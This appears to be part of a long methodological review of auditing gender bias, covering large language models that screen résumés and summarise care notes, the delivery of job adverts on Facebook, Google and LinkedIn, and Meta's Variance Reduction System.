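*Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models* (2025), by An, Huang and colleagues, reports the largest experiment to find a bias in women's favour. According to their own summary, VoxDev's *AI in hiring*, they created about 361,000 fictitious résumés with randomly assigned characteristics. The models gave women higher scores than equally qualified men, but gave Black men lower scores. Random assignment supports a causal claim much as identical copies do, because with so many résumés the women's and men's qualifications will be nearly the same on average.

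*Gender and Positional Biases in LLM-Based Hiring Decisions* (Rozado, 2025) gave 22 models a job description and two CVs, one with a man's name and one with a woman's, and asked which candidate was better. Every model chose women more often than men, and overall the models chose women in about 57% of decisions.

Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi (2025), in *Who Gets the Callback?*, also asked models to choose between a man and an equally qualified woman, but most favoured the man, the opposite result. They used 332,044 real job adverts and asked several medium-sized models, whose weights anyone can download, which candidate should get an interview for each job. The preference for men was stronger for better-paid jobs. Results varied widely between models, with Ministral choosing the woman for 1.4% of adverts and Gemma for 87.3%.

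In smaller studies, models tend to favour women. In *JobFair* (2024), each résumé had a male, a female and a neutral version, and seven of ten models scored the male versions significantly lower than the female ones. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities*, found a slight preference for women and for candidates who were not White.

All these researchers held qualifications constant, so differences in qualifications cannot explain why their results disagree. The disagreement must come from the models or from the tasks the researchers gave them.

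### Older and newer models

Gao and colleagues attribute their results to the age of the models. The only model from 2023 favoured men, and every later one favoured women or neither sex. They suspect the cause is post-training, in which developers adjust a model that has learned from raw text so that it follows instructions and behaves as people want. Gaebler and colleagues had suggested the same explanation, reasoning that developers use post-training to correct biases and may overcorrect.

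Comparing models by release date is weak evidence for this, especially when one side of the comparison has only one model. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) provides a better test because it compares models before and after post-training. Across 29 models and 177 occupations, demographic effects were small in models that had only been pre-trained. Post-training increased the advantage for women by 396%, to about five times its original size. That is well above the advantage women had in earlier experiments with human employers.

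This makes post-training the best-supported reason why chatbots often favour women in such tests, but it does not settle the conflict. An and colleagues included GPT-3.5 Turbo among the models they tested and report that women had the advantage, whereas Gao and colleagues found that a model of that name favoured men. OpenAI released several versions under the name, which may partly explain the difference, but one team also asked for a score and the other for a yes or no. Post-training alone also cannot explain the results of Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi, whose models dated from around 2024 and had mostly been post-trained.

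Other work suggests that gaps in either direction have shrunk. *Evaluating Bias in LLMs for Job-Resume Matching* (2025) reports less gender bias in the GPT-4 series and recent Llama models than in LLaMA-1 and the early Mistral models.

### Scores, yes-or-no answers and forced choices

Auditors can correctly test the same model in different ways and get different results. Suppose a model scores every woman 80.1 and an otherwise identical man 80.0. An auditor who compares scores will find a gap of 0.1 points and call it negligible. One who asks for a yes or no, with a pass mark of 75, will find no gap. One who makes the model choose between the two may find that it picks the woman every time.

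Evidence from real models fits this pattern. According to the Manhattan Institute's *Fairness in AI Decisions About People*, models favoured women in head-to-head choices but came close to parity when they rated résumés one at a time. *FAIRE* (2025) reports a similar contrast in GPT-4o, whose scores were mixed across professions while its rankings favoured women. Rozado's 57% and Gao and colleagues' gaps of under one point may therefore come from preferences of similar strength.

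Which format matters more depends on how the employer uses the software. If a company scores every applicant and interviews all those above 70, a difference of a tenth of a point will rarely affect who gets an interview. Asking the software for the best ten of 500 near-identical graduates is much closer to the forced choice.

Wilson and Caliskan's result may also be partly due to their use of an embedding model rather than a chatbot. Developers train embedding models only to measure how similar two texts are. Post-training that teaches chatbots to treat applicants fairly, or to favour women, might have little influence on those similarity scores. Testing this would require running the same underlying model on the same résumés, both as an embedding model and as a chatbot.

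Rozado's study and Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi's may disagree because they gave the models different amounts of information. The format does not explain the disagreement, since both studies forced a choice. Rozado's models had two full CVs, whereas Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi's had an advert and the statement that the candidates were equally qualified. With nothing else to separate the candidates, a model may fall back on stereotypes about who does the job. Economists call this statistical discrimination, and JobFair distinguishes it from a bias that persists however much the model learns about the applicant. Wang and colleagues found that leaving out information about qualifications harmed marginalised groups more, though mainly disabled candidates.

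### The order of the candidates

When a prompt included two candidates, most of the models Rozado tested tended to choose the one listed first, whatever the name. If a tester always listed the woman first, a model that always picked the first candidate would appear to favour women in 100% of cases.

Rozado presented each pair of CVs twice and swapped the names the second time, so the woman's name was on the stronger CV once and on the weaker CV once. If the CVs stay in the same places, the swap also puts each name first once. A model that chooses only by position or only by the CVs' content will then choose women exactly half the time.

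Balancing the order removes the false gap but can make a real one look smaller. Take a model that picks the first candidate in 60% of decisions and always picks the woman in the other 40%. With balanced order, women win half of the first group and all of the second:

0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 100% = 70%

Without its tendency to choose the first candidate, the model would have chosen a woman every time. Two models that choose women equally often overall can therefore differ in how strongly gender affects their choices.

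An employer's software doesn't balance the order in which it presents candidates to the model. If it lists applicants by the date they applied and men tend to apply earlier, a model that prefers the first candidate will favour men even if it ignores names. A paired test with balanced order would miss this because balancing cancels out the effect of order. An auditor of the deployed system would need to know how it orders candidates.

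### Names, pronouns and stated gender

Testers can signal gender with a first name, pronouns or an explicit statement. In Rozado's test, adding a line that stated the candidate's gender increased the preference for women, as one would expect if names are an imperfect signal and the model responds to gender itself. This finding also rules out one simple explanation for Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi's results, that stating gender outright makes models favour men.

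In one test of pay advice, the results depended heavily on how the prompt indicated gender. *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* describes prompts written from two points of view. When the user wrote as an employee and included a sentence giving their pronouns, every model recommended higher pay for "he/him" than for "she/her", by about $1,000 on average. When the user wrote as an employer and referred to the employee as "he" or "she", no model showed a significant difference. The largest gap was for users who gave "they/them" pronouns, who got recommendations $3,936 higher than users who included no pronoun sentence. Part of the effect may therefore have come from including the sentence at all.

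Tests that signal gender through names are closer to real hiring, because most applicants give a name and few write "I am a woman" on a CV. But the result of a test with ten names depends partly on which ten were chosen. Tests that state gender explicitly avoid this problem and show more clearly whether the model uses gender, though few recruiters would write such a prompt.

### Opposite gaps in different occupations

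In November 2026 the journal PNAS published *Automating inequality?*, a study from Bocconi University in Milan of how AI models write and screen job applications. Antipov (2026) describes the design in *Топовые нейросети поймали на сексизме и занижении зарплат женщинам в ИТ*, a report for a Russian security news site. Six models, including GPT 5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek 3.2, each wrote 60 résumés for each of 98 occupations, or 35,280 in total. The researchers changed only the applicant's gender in the request, then had models score each résumé and recommend a salary.

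Averaged over all occupations, women and men got almost the same scores. But in occupations where women hold less than 10% of the jobs, women scored about 2.7% lower than men, and in those where they hold more than 80%, they scored higher by a similar amount. When the researchers simulated a first round of selection, women were 4.8 percentage points less likely than men to get through in the most male-dominated occupations.

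A small difference in scores can change the outcome for many applicants because their scores tend to bunch together. If the cut-off is 80 out of 100 and many applicants score between 78 and 82, a two-point deduction moves a large share of them below the cut-off.

In this experiment, the model had also written the résumés, so a woman's résumé could score lower because of her stated gender or because of its wording. Women's résumés more often emphasised friendliness and willingness to help colleagues. To separate the two causes, the researchers kept the résumé the same and changed only the stated gender. The score could still change, which is the direct effect that a paired test measures. The different wording that the models had chosen for women and men also affected the scores.

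An earlier experiment with ChatGPT could not separate the effect of gender from that of experience as clearly. Science News' *Biased online images train AI bots to see women as younger* reports that ChatGPT wrote almost 17,300 résumés for each gender in 54 occupations. It presented the women as younger and less experienced, then gave their résumés lower scores, which could reflect the difference in experience. Douglas Guilbeault, one of the researchers, told Stanford University (2025) that the origin of such biases is hard to pinpoint, partly because AI companies keep their training methods secret.

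The wording also matters for employers who hide names. After the Bocconi researchers removed names, pronouns and other direct references, a program they had trained on the texts still guessed the intended gender correctly 81% of the time. As Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026) points out, this figure applies to the generated texts and doesn't measure how well anyone could guess the gender of real applicants. But if a chatbot knows applicants' gender when it writes their résumés, its choice of words can become a proxy for gender.

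Carlos Carrasco Farré, a professor at Toulouse Business School, considers the opposite gaps an explanation for why earlier studies contradicted one another, according to SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026). The arithmetic supports the idea. Suppose a model favours men by three points in male-dominated jobs and women by three points in female-dominated jobs. If 80% of a study's adverts are for male-dominated jobs, the average gap is

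0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 3 = 1.8 points in favour of men.

Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi also found that women did worse in male-dominated jobs and better in jobs associated with women.

Still, the choice of occupations can explain only part of the conflict. All 22 models Rozado tested favoured women across a wide range of professions, and the disparities Wilson and Caliskan found did not necessarily follow the share of women in each occupation, according to Brookings. The wording of the job advert might also matter. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), a study set in Japan, discusses earlier work in which adverts in male-dominated fields emphasised leadership and technical skill. ChatGPT reproduced this framing in that work when it assessed candidates.

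The Bocconi project's results seem to have changed. In December 2024, Elass, Gauthier and colleagues reported in *Generative AI and Labor Market Discrimination* that the project had so far found discrimination against women, strongest in male-dominated or highly unequal occupations. The published study found almost no average gender gap. Newer models or changes in the analysis may explain the difference.

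### More interviews, less pay

A model can favour women in one decision and men in another. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, for the same résumé, the model was more likely to hire a woman and rated her more qualified, but recommended paying her less. An auditor who looked only at hiring would have concluded that the model favoured women.

Most of the evidence on pay suggests that models recommend lower salaries for women. In the Bocconi study, models that were told the applicant's gender recommended 1.6% less for women on average, or about $79 a month on a salary of $5,000. In occupations with a particularly large pay gap, the difference reached about $186. When the researchers indicated gender by name instead of stating it, five of the six models still recommended less for women in those occupations, while GPT 5.4 recommended more. Scripps News' *Interactive*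 (2026) describes a Harvard and MIT study of 86,000 AI responses, in which the same candidate got different salary advice depending on gender. *AI negotiation advice steers women toward caregiving benefits* (Wilson, 2026) reports that models set lower salary targets for women.

The split may arise because the two questions draw on different things a model has learned. It may reproduce what women and men actually earn when asked what a person should earn, while its answer about whom to interview may reflect post-training that discourages discrimination against women. Nobody has yet shown this directly. The salary advice also does not in itself amount to lost wages, because a woman might ignore it and the employer might have offered the same salary anyway.

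### From a tested model to an employer's tool

In nearly all these experiments, researchers tested a model with a prompt they had written themselves. An employer's system has its own prompt and may combine the model with older software. Kyra Wilson told the University of Washington (2024) that researchers can only approximate many hiring systems because the systems are proprietary.

The prompt alone can change the result. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (2026) describes an experiment by Karvonen and Marks in which simple instructions against bias stopped working when the prompt included realistic context, as an employer's would. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points, in favour of Black and female candidates. The paper also cites an experiment on White and Hispanic names in which acceptance rates shifted across 820 wordings of the prompt. A model that passes a paired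 test with one prompt could therefore fail with the prompt used in a product.

Vendors and employers can't rely on changing the prompt to remove the bias. In the Bocconi study, asking the models to be gender-neutral made little difference. According to Carrasco Farré, asking them to favour women raised women's scores by more than 20%, many times the original gap. More detail on education and experience reduced the differences between the résumés that the models wrote for women and men, but the bias in assessing them remained.

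Anyone with access to the employer's tool can run a paired test on it, using the actual prompt and job adverts. The result would support a causal claim about that tool, at least until the vendor changes the model. Finding out how many women or men lost out on a job would still require records of real decisions.

### Care notes summarised by language models

Social workers in England keep long case notes on the older people they support, and some councils use language models to summarise these notes. A summary can affect how much help a person gets, because councils allocate care according to need. In *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (2025), Rickman, a researcher at the London School of Economics, used a paired test to find out whether models describe women's and men's needs differently.

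Rickman took the real notes on 617 people from a London council and made a second version of each, changing only the gender. Four models then summarised both versions: Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemma, both released in 2024, and two older models for comparison. This produced 29,616 pairs of summaries, or 48 for each person. A summary has no single result to compare, so Rickman chose to compare how positive or negative the language was, how often particular words appeared and which topics the summaries covered.

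Gemma showed the largest differences. Its summaries of men included more about physical and mental health problems, and used words such as "disabled", "unable" and "complex" more often. In one pair, based on notes that differed only in gender, both summaries described an 84-year-old living alone. The man's summary listed a complex medical history, poor mobility and no care package, while the woman's described her as independent despite her limitations and able to look after her personal care. Llama 3 showed no gender difference on any of the measures.

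The design is strong because the notes were real and the two versions described the same needs, so a difference in health vocabulary can't be due to men in the sample being more ill. The measures are less direct evidence of harm, because Rickman did not ask social workers to decide on care from the summaries. The size of any effect on the help women receive is therefore unknown. Social workers may know the person or go back to the full notes, which could reduce the effect.

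A Guardian headline in August 2025 attributed the problem to AI tools used by English councils. The study tested models that a council's supplier might or might not use, not the tools themselves, and the two newer models produced opposite results. If a council's tool runs on the version of Gemma that Rickman tested, with a similar prompt, the result is a good reason to expect it to understate women's needs. The findings are mildly reassuring if the tool runs on Llama 3. For any other model, they show little more than that such bias can occur, and councils have seldom disclosed which model they use. Google had also released newer versions of Gemma by the time the study appeared.

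A council could settle the question for its own tool by repeating the test. It already has the notes, and Rickman published the code. It would need to swap the gender in a sample of the notes, run both versions through the tool with its usual settings, and have social workers decide how much care each person needs without knowing which version they are reading.

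## Buying adverts to see who is shown them

When an employer buys an advert on Facebook, Google or LinkedIn, the platform decides which of its users see it. Researchers can study this decision by buying adverts themselves and reading the reports that every advertiser gets, which on Facebook include the numbers of women and men who saw each advert. If a platform shows an advert mostly to one sex and the advertiser did not ask for that, researchers call the result delivery skew.

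### How an advert reaches a person

The advertiser supplies the text and picture, sets a budget and describes the audience, such as all adults in North Carolina. Describing the audience is called targeting. The advertiser also picks an objective. With a "reach" objective, the platform tries to show the advert to as many people as possible. With a "conversion" objective, it looks for people likely to act on the advert, for example by applying for the job.

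Each time a user's screen has room for an advert, the platform holds an auction among the adverts aimed at that person. The highest bid does not always win. On Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, the winner is the advert with the highest total value, for which Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula

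total value = bid × estimated action rate + quality score

The estimated action rate is Meta's prediction of how likely this person is to do what the advertiser wants, such as clicking. Meta's software usually sets the bid too, within the advertiser's budget.

Small differences in these numbers can have a large effect on who sees an advert. Suppose a garage bids $2 for a click on an advert for a mechanic's job, and Meta predicts that 3% of men and 2% of women would click. Leaving the quality score aside, the advert is worth 6 cents for a man and 4 cents for a woman. If the best rival advert is worth 5 cents for everyone, the garage reaches only men, even though Meta expected women to click two-thirds as often. Now suppose Meta predicts 3% for both sexes, but the best rival advert is worth 7 cents for a woman and 5 cents for a man. The garage again reaches only men, and its report looks the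 same in both cases.

When an advert is shown to more men than women, an auditor has to rule out several other explanations before blaming the platform's predictions. The advertiser may have targeted men, or asked the platform to maximise clicks when men were more likely to click. More men may have been online while the advert ran. Rival advertisers may have bid more to reach women.

### Simulated women and men

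*Automated Experiments on Ad Privacy Settings* (Datta, Tschantz and Datta, 2014) reports a sock puppet audit of the adverts that Google places on other companies' websites. In May 2014, software opened 1,000 browser profiles and set the gender on Google's Ad Settings page to female for half and male for the rest. Every profile visited 100 popular employment websites and then loaded a news site, the Times of India, where the software recorded the adverts. Each group saw about 21,700 adverts. Two adverts for a coaching service that promised executive jobs at "$200k+" appeared 1,852 times for the male profiles and 318 times for the female ones.

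Each group saw more than 500 different adverts, so a few were bound to appear more often in one group by luck. The researchers therefore trained a program to guess a profile's gender from its adverts, using 900 profiles, and tested it on the other 100. It was right 93% of the time. To check whether this could be luck, they shuffled the gender labels a million times, only among profiles that had run together. Fewer than one in 20,000 shuffles gave a result as good.

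Because the software assigned gender at random, the gender setting must have caused the difference. But Datta and colleagues had not placed the adverts themselves, and they say they cannot assign responsibility. The coaching service may have asked Google to target men, other advertisers may have outbid it to reach women, or Google's own predictions may have favoured men. When the researchers repeated the experiment in July 2014, the adverts as a whole no longer differed significantly by gender, although the coaching adverts, which appeared only 48 times, all went to male profiles. The experiment is weak evidence about how Google advertised well-paid jobs in general, though it is good evidence about one advertiser's campaign in one month.

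### The price of reaching women

Researchers who buy the adverts themselves know what targeting they chose. Lambrecht and Tucker (2019), in *Algorithmic Bias?*, ran an advert for careers in science, technology, engineering and maths that they intended to reach women and men equally, but fewer women than men saw it. Their explanation is that advertisers particularly want to reach younger women, so views by them cost more, and an algorithm that selects the cheapest views shows the advert to more men. Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019) note in *Discrimination through optimization* that women were more likely than men to click on the advert, so a lack of interest among women does not explain the gap.

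If an advert reaches fewer women because they cost more to reach, a larger budget should raise the share of women, because the advertiser can win more of the expensive auctions. Ali and colleagues tested this on Facebook by running one advert, targeted at the same audience, with daily budgets of $1 to $50. Men made up over 55% of the people shown the advert at very low budgets and under 45% at high ones. Competing bids can therefore produce a noticeable skew, whatever the platform predicts about women's and men's interests.

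The price difference also appears in data from Google. For *Into the Unknown*, Corpus and Koenecke (2026) worked with a US state agency that was advertising a website for people starting businesses. In early 2025 they ran separate Google Search adverts for women and for men and split the budget equally between them. In the campaign designed to get clicks, men made up 52.2% of the views, which implies that views by women cost about 10% more than views by men. Google had inferred the users' gender, so some labels may have been wrong.

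### Pictures that nobody could see

Two adverts with the same budget, target audience and running time face the same competing adverts, so competition cannot explain why they reach different people. Ali and colleagues used this to isolate the effect of an advert's content. They ran an advert for bodybuilding alongside one for cosmetics, both open to all US adults. On average, over 75% of the people who saw the bodybuilding advert were men, and over 90% of those who saw the cosmetics advert were women. When the adverts contained only a link, with no text or picture, the audiences were much closer, at 48% and 40% men respectively. Adding the picture restored most of the gap.

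The skew was there from the start, which suggests that Facebook had not learned from the first viewers' clicks that men liked one advert and women the other. When the researchers swapped the two pictures after six and a half hours, the gender proportions reversed within an hour, with no significant change in how often women or men clicked.

To test whether software was analysing the pictures in adverts, the researchers took five pictures they expected to appeal to men and five they expected to appeal to women, and made them 98% transparent. People saw only a white square, but the file still contained the picture. The adverts were targeted at all US users. Men made up about 60% of the people shown the invisible "male" pictures and about 45% of those shown the invisible "female" ones, nearly the same as for the visible versions. Viewers could not have reacted to pictures they couldn't see,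 so Facebook must have classified the images automatically and used the result to decide who was shown each advert.

The researchers then advertised 11 kinds of job, each with five different pictures, to the same target audience. In total, over 90% of the people shown the lumber adverts were men, while over 65% of those shown the janitor adverts were women. The adverts shown most heavily to women were for supermarket cashiers, at 85%. Housing adverts showed little skew by gender, although they did by race.

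These experiments traced the skew to how Facebook delivered the adverts, but Facebook could still answer that more men are qualified to be lumberjacks. The researchers had also asked for clicks, so the company could say it was following their instructions.

### Domino's drivers and Instacart drivers

Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021), in *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*, designed a test to separate the effect of gender from that of qualifications. They advertised pairs of jobs that require similar qualifications but employ different proportions of men and women. One pair was for delivery drivers at Domino's, which delivers pizza, and Instacart, which delivers groceries. According to figures the researchers cite, 98% of Domino's drivers are men and more than half of Instacart's are women. If the platform chooses whom to show the adverts to by qualifications,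 women should make up about the same share of both audiences, but if it chooses by who already does the job, their share should be larger for the Instacart advert.

They chose two more pairs in the same way. For software engineers they used Nvidia, where about 14% of technical staff were women, and Netflix, where 35% were. For sales associates they used the car dealer Leith Automotive and the jeweller Reeds. Nationally, women hold 17.9% of such jobs at car dealers and 62% at jewellery stores.

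The audience came from North Carolina's public voter records, which give each voter's name, county and gender. The researchers uploaded lists of between 790,000 and 955,000 people, with roughly equal numbers of women and men, and the platforms matched the names to accounts. LinkedIn matched about 12% of the names. Both adverts in a pair ran at the same time to the same list, and each had a $50 budget and neutral wording. The Facebook adverts pictured a logo or an office. The researchers repeated each comparison on three lists and ran all the adverts in February 2021.

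They could not find out what share of the people online were women, but their design kept that share, and the competition from other advertisers, the same for both adverts. They therefore compared the two audiences with each other instead of with an even split of men and women, using the same kind of z-test that Bommasani and colleagues applied to selection rates.

Facebook reports how many women and men saw an advert. LinkedIn reports viewers' counties but not their gender, so the researchers inferred gender from county. They split the state's counties into two halves and uploaded a list containing only men from one half and only women from the other. A view from a county in the first half then counted as a man's. On other lists they swapped the halves, to tell a difference between the sexes from a difference between regions.

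On Facebook, all nine comparisons showed significant skew, in the same direction as the gender imbalance in the existing workforces. Men made up a larger share of the audience for Domino's adverts than for Instacart's, and women made up a larger share for Netflix's than for Nvidia's. For the sales jobs, the z-score was at least 11, far above the significance threshold of 1.96. If each advert had 5,000 views and about half of the viewers were women, a z-score of 11 would mean that the share of women differed by about 11 percentage points between the two adverts.

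The z-test assumes that views are independent, but one person may see an advert several times, which would make the evidence look stronger than it is. Even if everyone saw the advert four times, though, a z of 11 would fall only to about 5.5.

### What the LinkedIn result can rule out

On LinkedIn, eight of the nine comparisons showed no significant skew. The table gives the results for one of the three sets of runs. The shares of women and the ranges are calculated from the view counts that Imana and colleagues published.

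| Job | Women, company with more male staff | Women, company with more female staff | Gap in percentage points | Gaps that fit the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery driver | Domino's, 49.2% | Instacart, 54.5% | 5.3 | −1.2 to 11.8 |
| Software engineer | Nvidia, 52.7% | Netflix, 53.1% | 0.5 | −5.7 to 6.7 |
| Sales associate | Leith, 52.5% | Reeds, 46.4% | −6.1 | −13.7 to 1.5 |

A positive gap means that the skew is in the same direction as the gender skew in the workforce. The three gaps average almost exactly zero, so there is no sign of a general tendency. But each comparison is imprecise, because each advert had only 305 to 512 views by people whose gender was known. The comparison for delivery drivers would usually have missed a real gap of five points.

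The researchers say that the one significant LinkedIn result, for the sales jobs, went in the opposite direction to what they expected, but they also say that more women saw the Reeds advert, which is what they had expected. The result may mean little either way, since nine tests have a 37% chance of producing at least one significant result by luck.

Inferring gender from county could also have hidden part of a real gap. LinkedIn doesn't report a location if two or fewer people there saw the advert, so the gender was unknown for 31% to 44% of views. LinkedIn also matched people by first and last name alone, so a man on the list could match a namesake in a county assigned to women, and his view would count as a woman's. If this happened to 10% of viewers of each sex, a true gap of 10 points would appear as 8.

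LinkedIn may have had a skew, but probably a smaller one than the z of 11 suggests for Facebook. Korolova said that LinkedIn might be better at suppressing bias, or that Facebook might be better at picking up real-world cues (MarketBeat, 2021). An outside test cannot distinguish between these explanations.

### Are the paired jobs really alike?

The case against Facebook depends on women and men being equally qualified for both jobs in a pair. It is most convincing for the drivers, because both jobs mainly require the ability to drive. It is weaker for the software engineers, because Nvidia makes chips and Netflix streams films, so they may want different specialisms. A car dealer may also prefer someone who has sold cars before. If more men than women have done so, a platform that knew its users' work histories could show men the advert more often for that reason.

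Such differences are unlikely to explain the whole result, as they would have to favour men at the more male company in all three pairs. The workforce figures are a smaller problem. The 98% for Domino's comes from a pay-gap report on its British stores, while the adverts were for jobs in North Carolina. But the researchers used these figures only to predict the direction of the skew. Even if the figures were wrong, the two audiences should still have matched on a platform that showed adverts based only on qualifications.

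Men and women with similar qualifications may also differ in which jobs interest them. Instacart's drivers pick the groceries off the shelves as well as deliver them, and more women than men may want that job. If so, Facebook's predictions could be accurate, and the skew would reflect users' preferences. Whether that justifies the skew is a matter of judgement. A woman who would have applied to Domino's loses the chance to see the advert because other women tend not to click on it.

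### When the advertiser asks for clicks

Imana and colleagues had used the conversion objective, so Facebook could say that it was only looking for likely applicants, as they had asked. They therefore ran the Facebook adverts again with the reach objective, which advertisers choose to get as many viewers as possible. The gap between the paired adverts shrank for all three kinds of job, but remained significant in seven of nine runs. The choice of objective explains some of the skew, but Facebook's delivery still produced skew when the advertiser had not asked for clicks or applications.

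Corpus and Koenecke found that the objective can matter even more on Google Search. Before they divided the budget by gender, the state agency ran two campaigns for 31 weeks in 2024 that differed only in their bidding instructions. Men accounted for 55.0% of the views in the campaign set to maximise clicks, and 48.6% in the one set to maximise conversions, meaning further clicks on useful links within the agency's website.

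More men than women may search for business terms, which could explain an audience of 55% men but not the difference between the campaigns, because both used the same search terms. Men clicked on the adverts more often, while women were slightly more likely to go on to a useful page. Corpus and Koenecke suggest that men's higher click rate explains the difference, but they could not confirm this from outside. The agency wanted to reach women and men equally, but a setting chosen by its marketing contractor had made a difference of more than six percentage points.

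### Mechanics, pilots and nursery nurses

The campaign group Global Witness used a simpler version of the method in the UK in 2021. It bought Facebook adverts that linked to real vacancies for four jobs. Its only restriction was that viewers be adults in the UK, according to The Independent's *Facebook accused of allowing sexist job advertising by campaign group*. In 2023 it extended the experiment to five more countries. Ekklesia gives the combined figures and those for the Netherlands, and a CNN report carried by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre gives those for India and South Africa.

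| Country | Job | Who saw the advert |
|---|---|---|
| UK, 2021 | Mechanic | 96% men |
| UK, 2021 | Nursery nurse | 95% women |
| UK, 2021 | Pilot | 75% men |
| UK, 2021 | Psychologist | 77% women |
| Netherlands, 2023 | Receptionist | 97% women |
| Netherlands, 2023 | Chef | 79% men |
| India, 2023 | Psychologist | 39% women |
| South Africa, 2023 | Pilot | 45% women |
| France, Ireland, Netherlands, India, South Africa and UK, 2023 | Mechanic | 90.9% men |
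| The same six countries, 2023 | Preschool teacher | 78.6% women |

The figures for India and South Africa, which look like exceptions, are hard to interpret without knowing who was online. If only a quarter of the available users in India were women, an audience that was 39% women would mean that Facebook had shown the psychologist advert disproportionately to women. The paired adverts in the academic studies provide a baseline that a single advert lacks.

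| Rival explanation | Ali and colleagues | Imana and colleagues | Global Witness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeting by the advertiser | Same audience for all job adverts | Same gender-balanced list for both adverts | All adults in the country |
| Who was online, and rival bids | Adverts ran at the same time | Adverts ran at the same time | No matched pairs |
| Objective | Clicks | Conversions, then reach | One of Facebook's standard objectives |
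| Qualifications | Not controlled | Similar jobs in each pair | Not controlled |

The missing controls hardly matter for the largest gaps. Women made up about 4% of the UK audience for the mechanic advert and 95% of the audience for the nursery nurse advert. Differences in who was online or in rival bids could not plausibly account for a gap of some 90 points, so the content of the advert must have determined most of it. The controls matter more for the pilot advert in South Africa, where the gap was 10 points, about as large as the one Ali and colleagues produced by changing the budget.

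Global Witness's results cannot show how much of the skew reflects qualifications, because far more women than men train as nursery nurses and the experiment did not include a similar job with a mostly male workforce for comparison. Facebook did not deny that its system was responsible. A spokesperson told Global Witness that Facebook considers different kinds of information to show people adverts "they will be most interested in". A Dutch equality body later ruled against Meta in a case based on this work. According to KVIA, the body thought Meta should have monitored and adjusted its algorithm.

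In 2021, Global Witness also submitted job adverts to Facebook that excluded women or people over 55. Facebook approved the adverts, and Global Witness withdrew them before anyone saw them. An employer in the UK could therefore have excluded women on purpose at the time, so researchers cannot tell from the audience of somebody else's advert alone whether the employer or the algorithm excluded women.

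The German organisation AlgorithmWatch ran a similar test on Google and Facebook and found much smaller differences on Google. In its *Automated discrimination*, the gap between the most female and the most male audience on Google was never more than 20 percentage points, and it did not follow stereotypes consistently. In Germany, the advert that Google showed most to women was for truck drivers. But Google required the testers to set their own price per click, while Facebook's software chose the bids, so the results are not directly comparable.

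### Meta's Variance Reduction System

In June 2022 Meta settled a US government case over housing adverts and agreed to change how it delivers them, according to the Justice Department. The result was the Variance Reduction System (VRS), which Meta introduced for housing adverts in 2023 and later for employment and credit adverts, according to *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads* (2024).

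The system compares two shares for each advert. One is women's share of all the adverts that Meta showed to the eligible audience over the past 30 days. The other is women's share of the views of this advert. If women account for 50% of the general views and 60% of the advert's, the variance is

½ × (|0.5 − 0.4| + |0.5 − 0.6|) = 0.1, or 10%

The VRS then raises or lowers the advertiser's bids to bring the two shares closer together. In the garage example, raising the bid for women from $2 to $3 would lift the advert's value from 4 cents to 6 and win the auction. The VRS uses a numerical summary of the user, and the latest measurement of variance, to predict whether a higher or a lower bid would reduce the variance, without receiving the user's gender. Under the settlement, the variance for gender must be no more than 10% for at least 91.7% of housing adverts with 1,000 or more views.

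This target counts views, not people. Imana and colleagues point out in their 2025 evaluation that an advert that 100 men see once each and one woman sees 100 times would count as perfectly balanced. The settlement's outside reviewer recalculates the variance from figures that Meta supplies and does not run test adverts.

For the 2025 evaluation, researchers ran the same test advert with and without Meta's Variance Reduction System, which they switched on by declaring the advert to be about housing. They couldn't use real housing or job adverts, because Meta requires advertisers to declare those, so they advertised hair products, golf, education, insurance and finance.

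For race, Meta's Variance Reduction System (VRS) clearly worked, cutting the variance from over 10% to under 10% in all 18 comparisons. For gender, it had little to correct, since the variance was already below 5% without it in 15 of 18 comparisons. The researchers had to estimate Meta's baseline from the adverts that ran with the VRS, which probably makes the VRS look somewhat more accurate than it is.

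The low gender variance is surprising given the 2019 results. The researchers chose the hair product and golf adverts expecting strong skew, yet at least half of those runs stayed below 5% without correction. Meta may have changed its ordinary delivery since 2019, or these adverts may have sent weaker signals than the adverts for bodybuilding and cosmetics.

The VRS also reduced the average number of people an advert reached by 9.8% and raised the cost of reaching a thousand people by 12%. In all three runs of the hair product advert that measured gender, fewer women and fewer men saw the advert with the VRS than without it. The researchers got better results by dividing the budget equally among groups and running a separate advert for each. Most US employers could not do this, because Meta no longer lets them target job adverts by gender.

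There is less evidence for job adverts. Black people made up 60% to 65% of the hair product advert's viewers without the VRS, 55% to 60% when the researchers declared the advert to be about employment or credit, and 43% to 44% when they declared it to be about housing. The system therefore seems to correct employment adverts much less than housing adverts, at least for race. The researchers did not make this comparison for gender.

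The 2019 and 2021 figures for US job adverts predate the VRS, so they do not show how Facebook delivers such adverts now. But the mechanism behind those figures is still in use. *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments* (2025) describes an auction that combines the bid with a prediction of how relevant the advert is to the user.

Large gaps also persist among adverts outside housing, employment and credit. *Gender-based discrepancies in the algorithmic delivery of political ads on social media* (2026) reports that men made up 71% of the viewers of far-right parties' adverts on Facebook and Instagram in Sweden and 61% in Finland, while women made up 56% of the viewers of far-left parties' adverts in Sweden and 57% in Finland. These shares include the effects of any targeting by the parties, so the cause is as uncertain as it was for Google's coaching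 adverts in 2014.

The settlement placed Meta under court oversight until 27 June 2026, according to the Justice Department. An auditor can no longer measure the VRS's effect by running a job advert without it, because Meta refuses to run job adverts that are not declared as such. But the Domino's and Instacart test works with the VRS on. Anyone with a few hundred dollars and a voter list could run the two adverts again, and a gap between their audiences would show that the VRS had not removed the skew.

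## Collecting search results and rankings from outside

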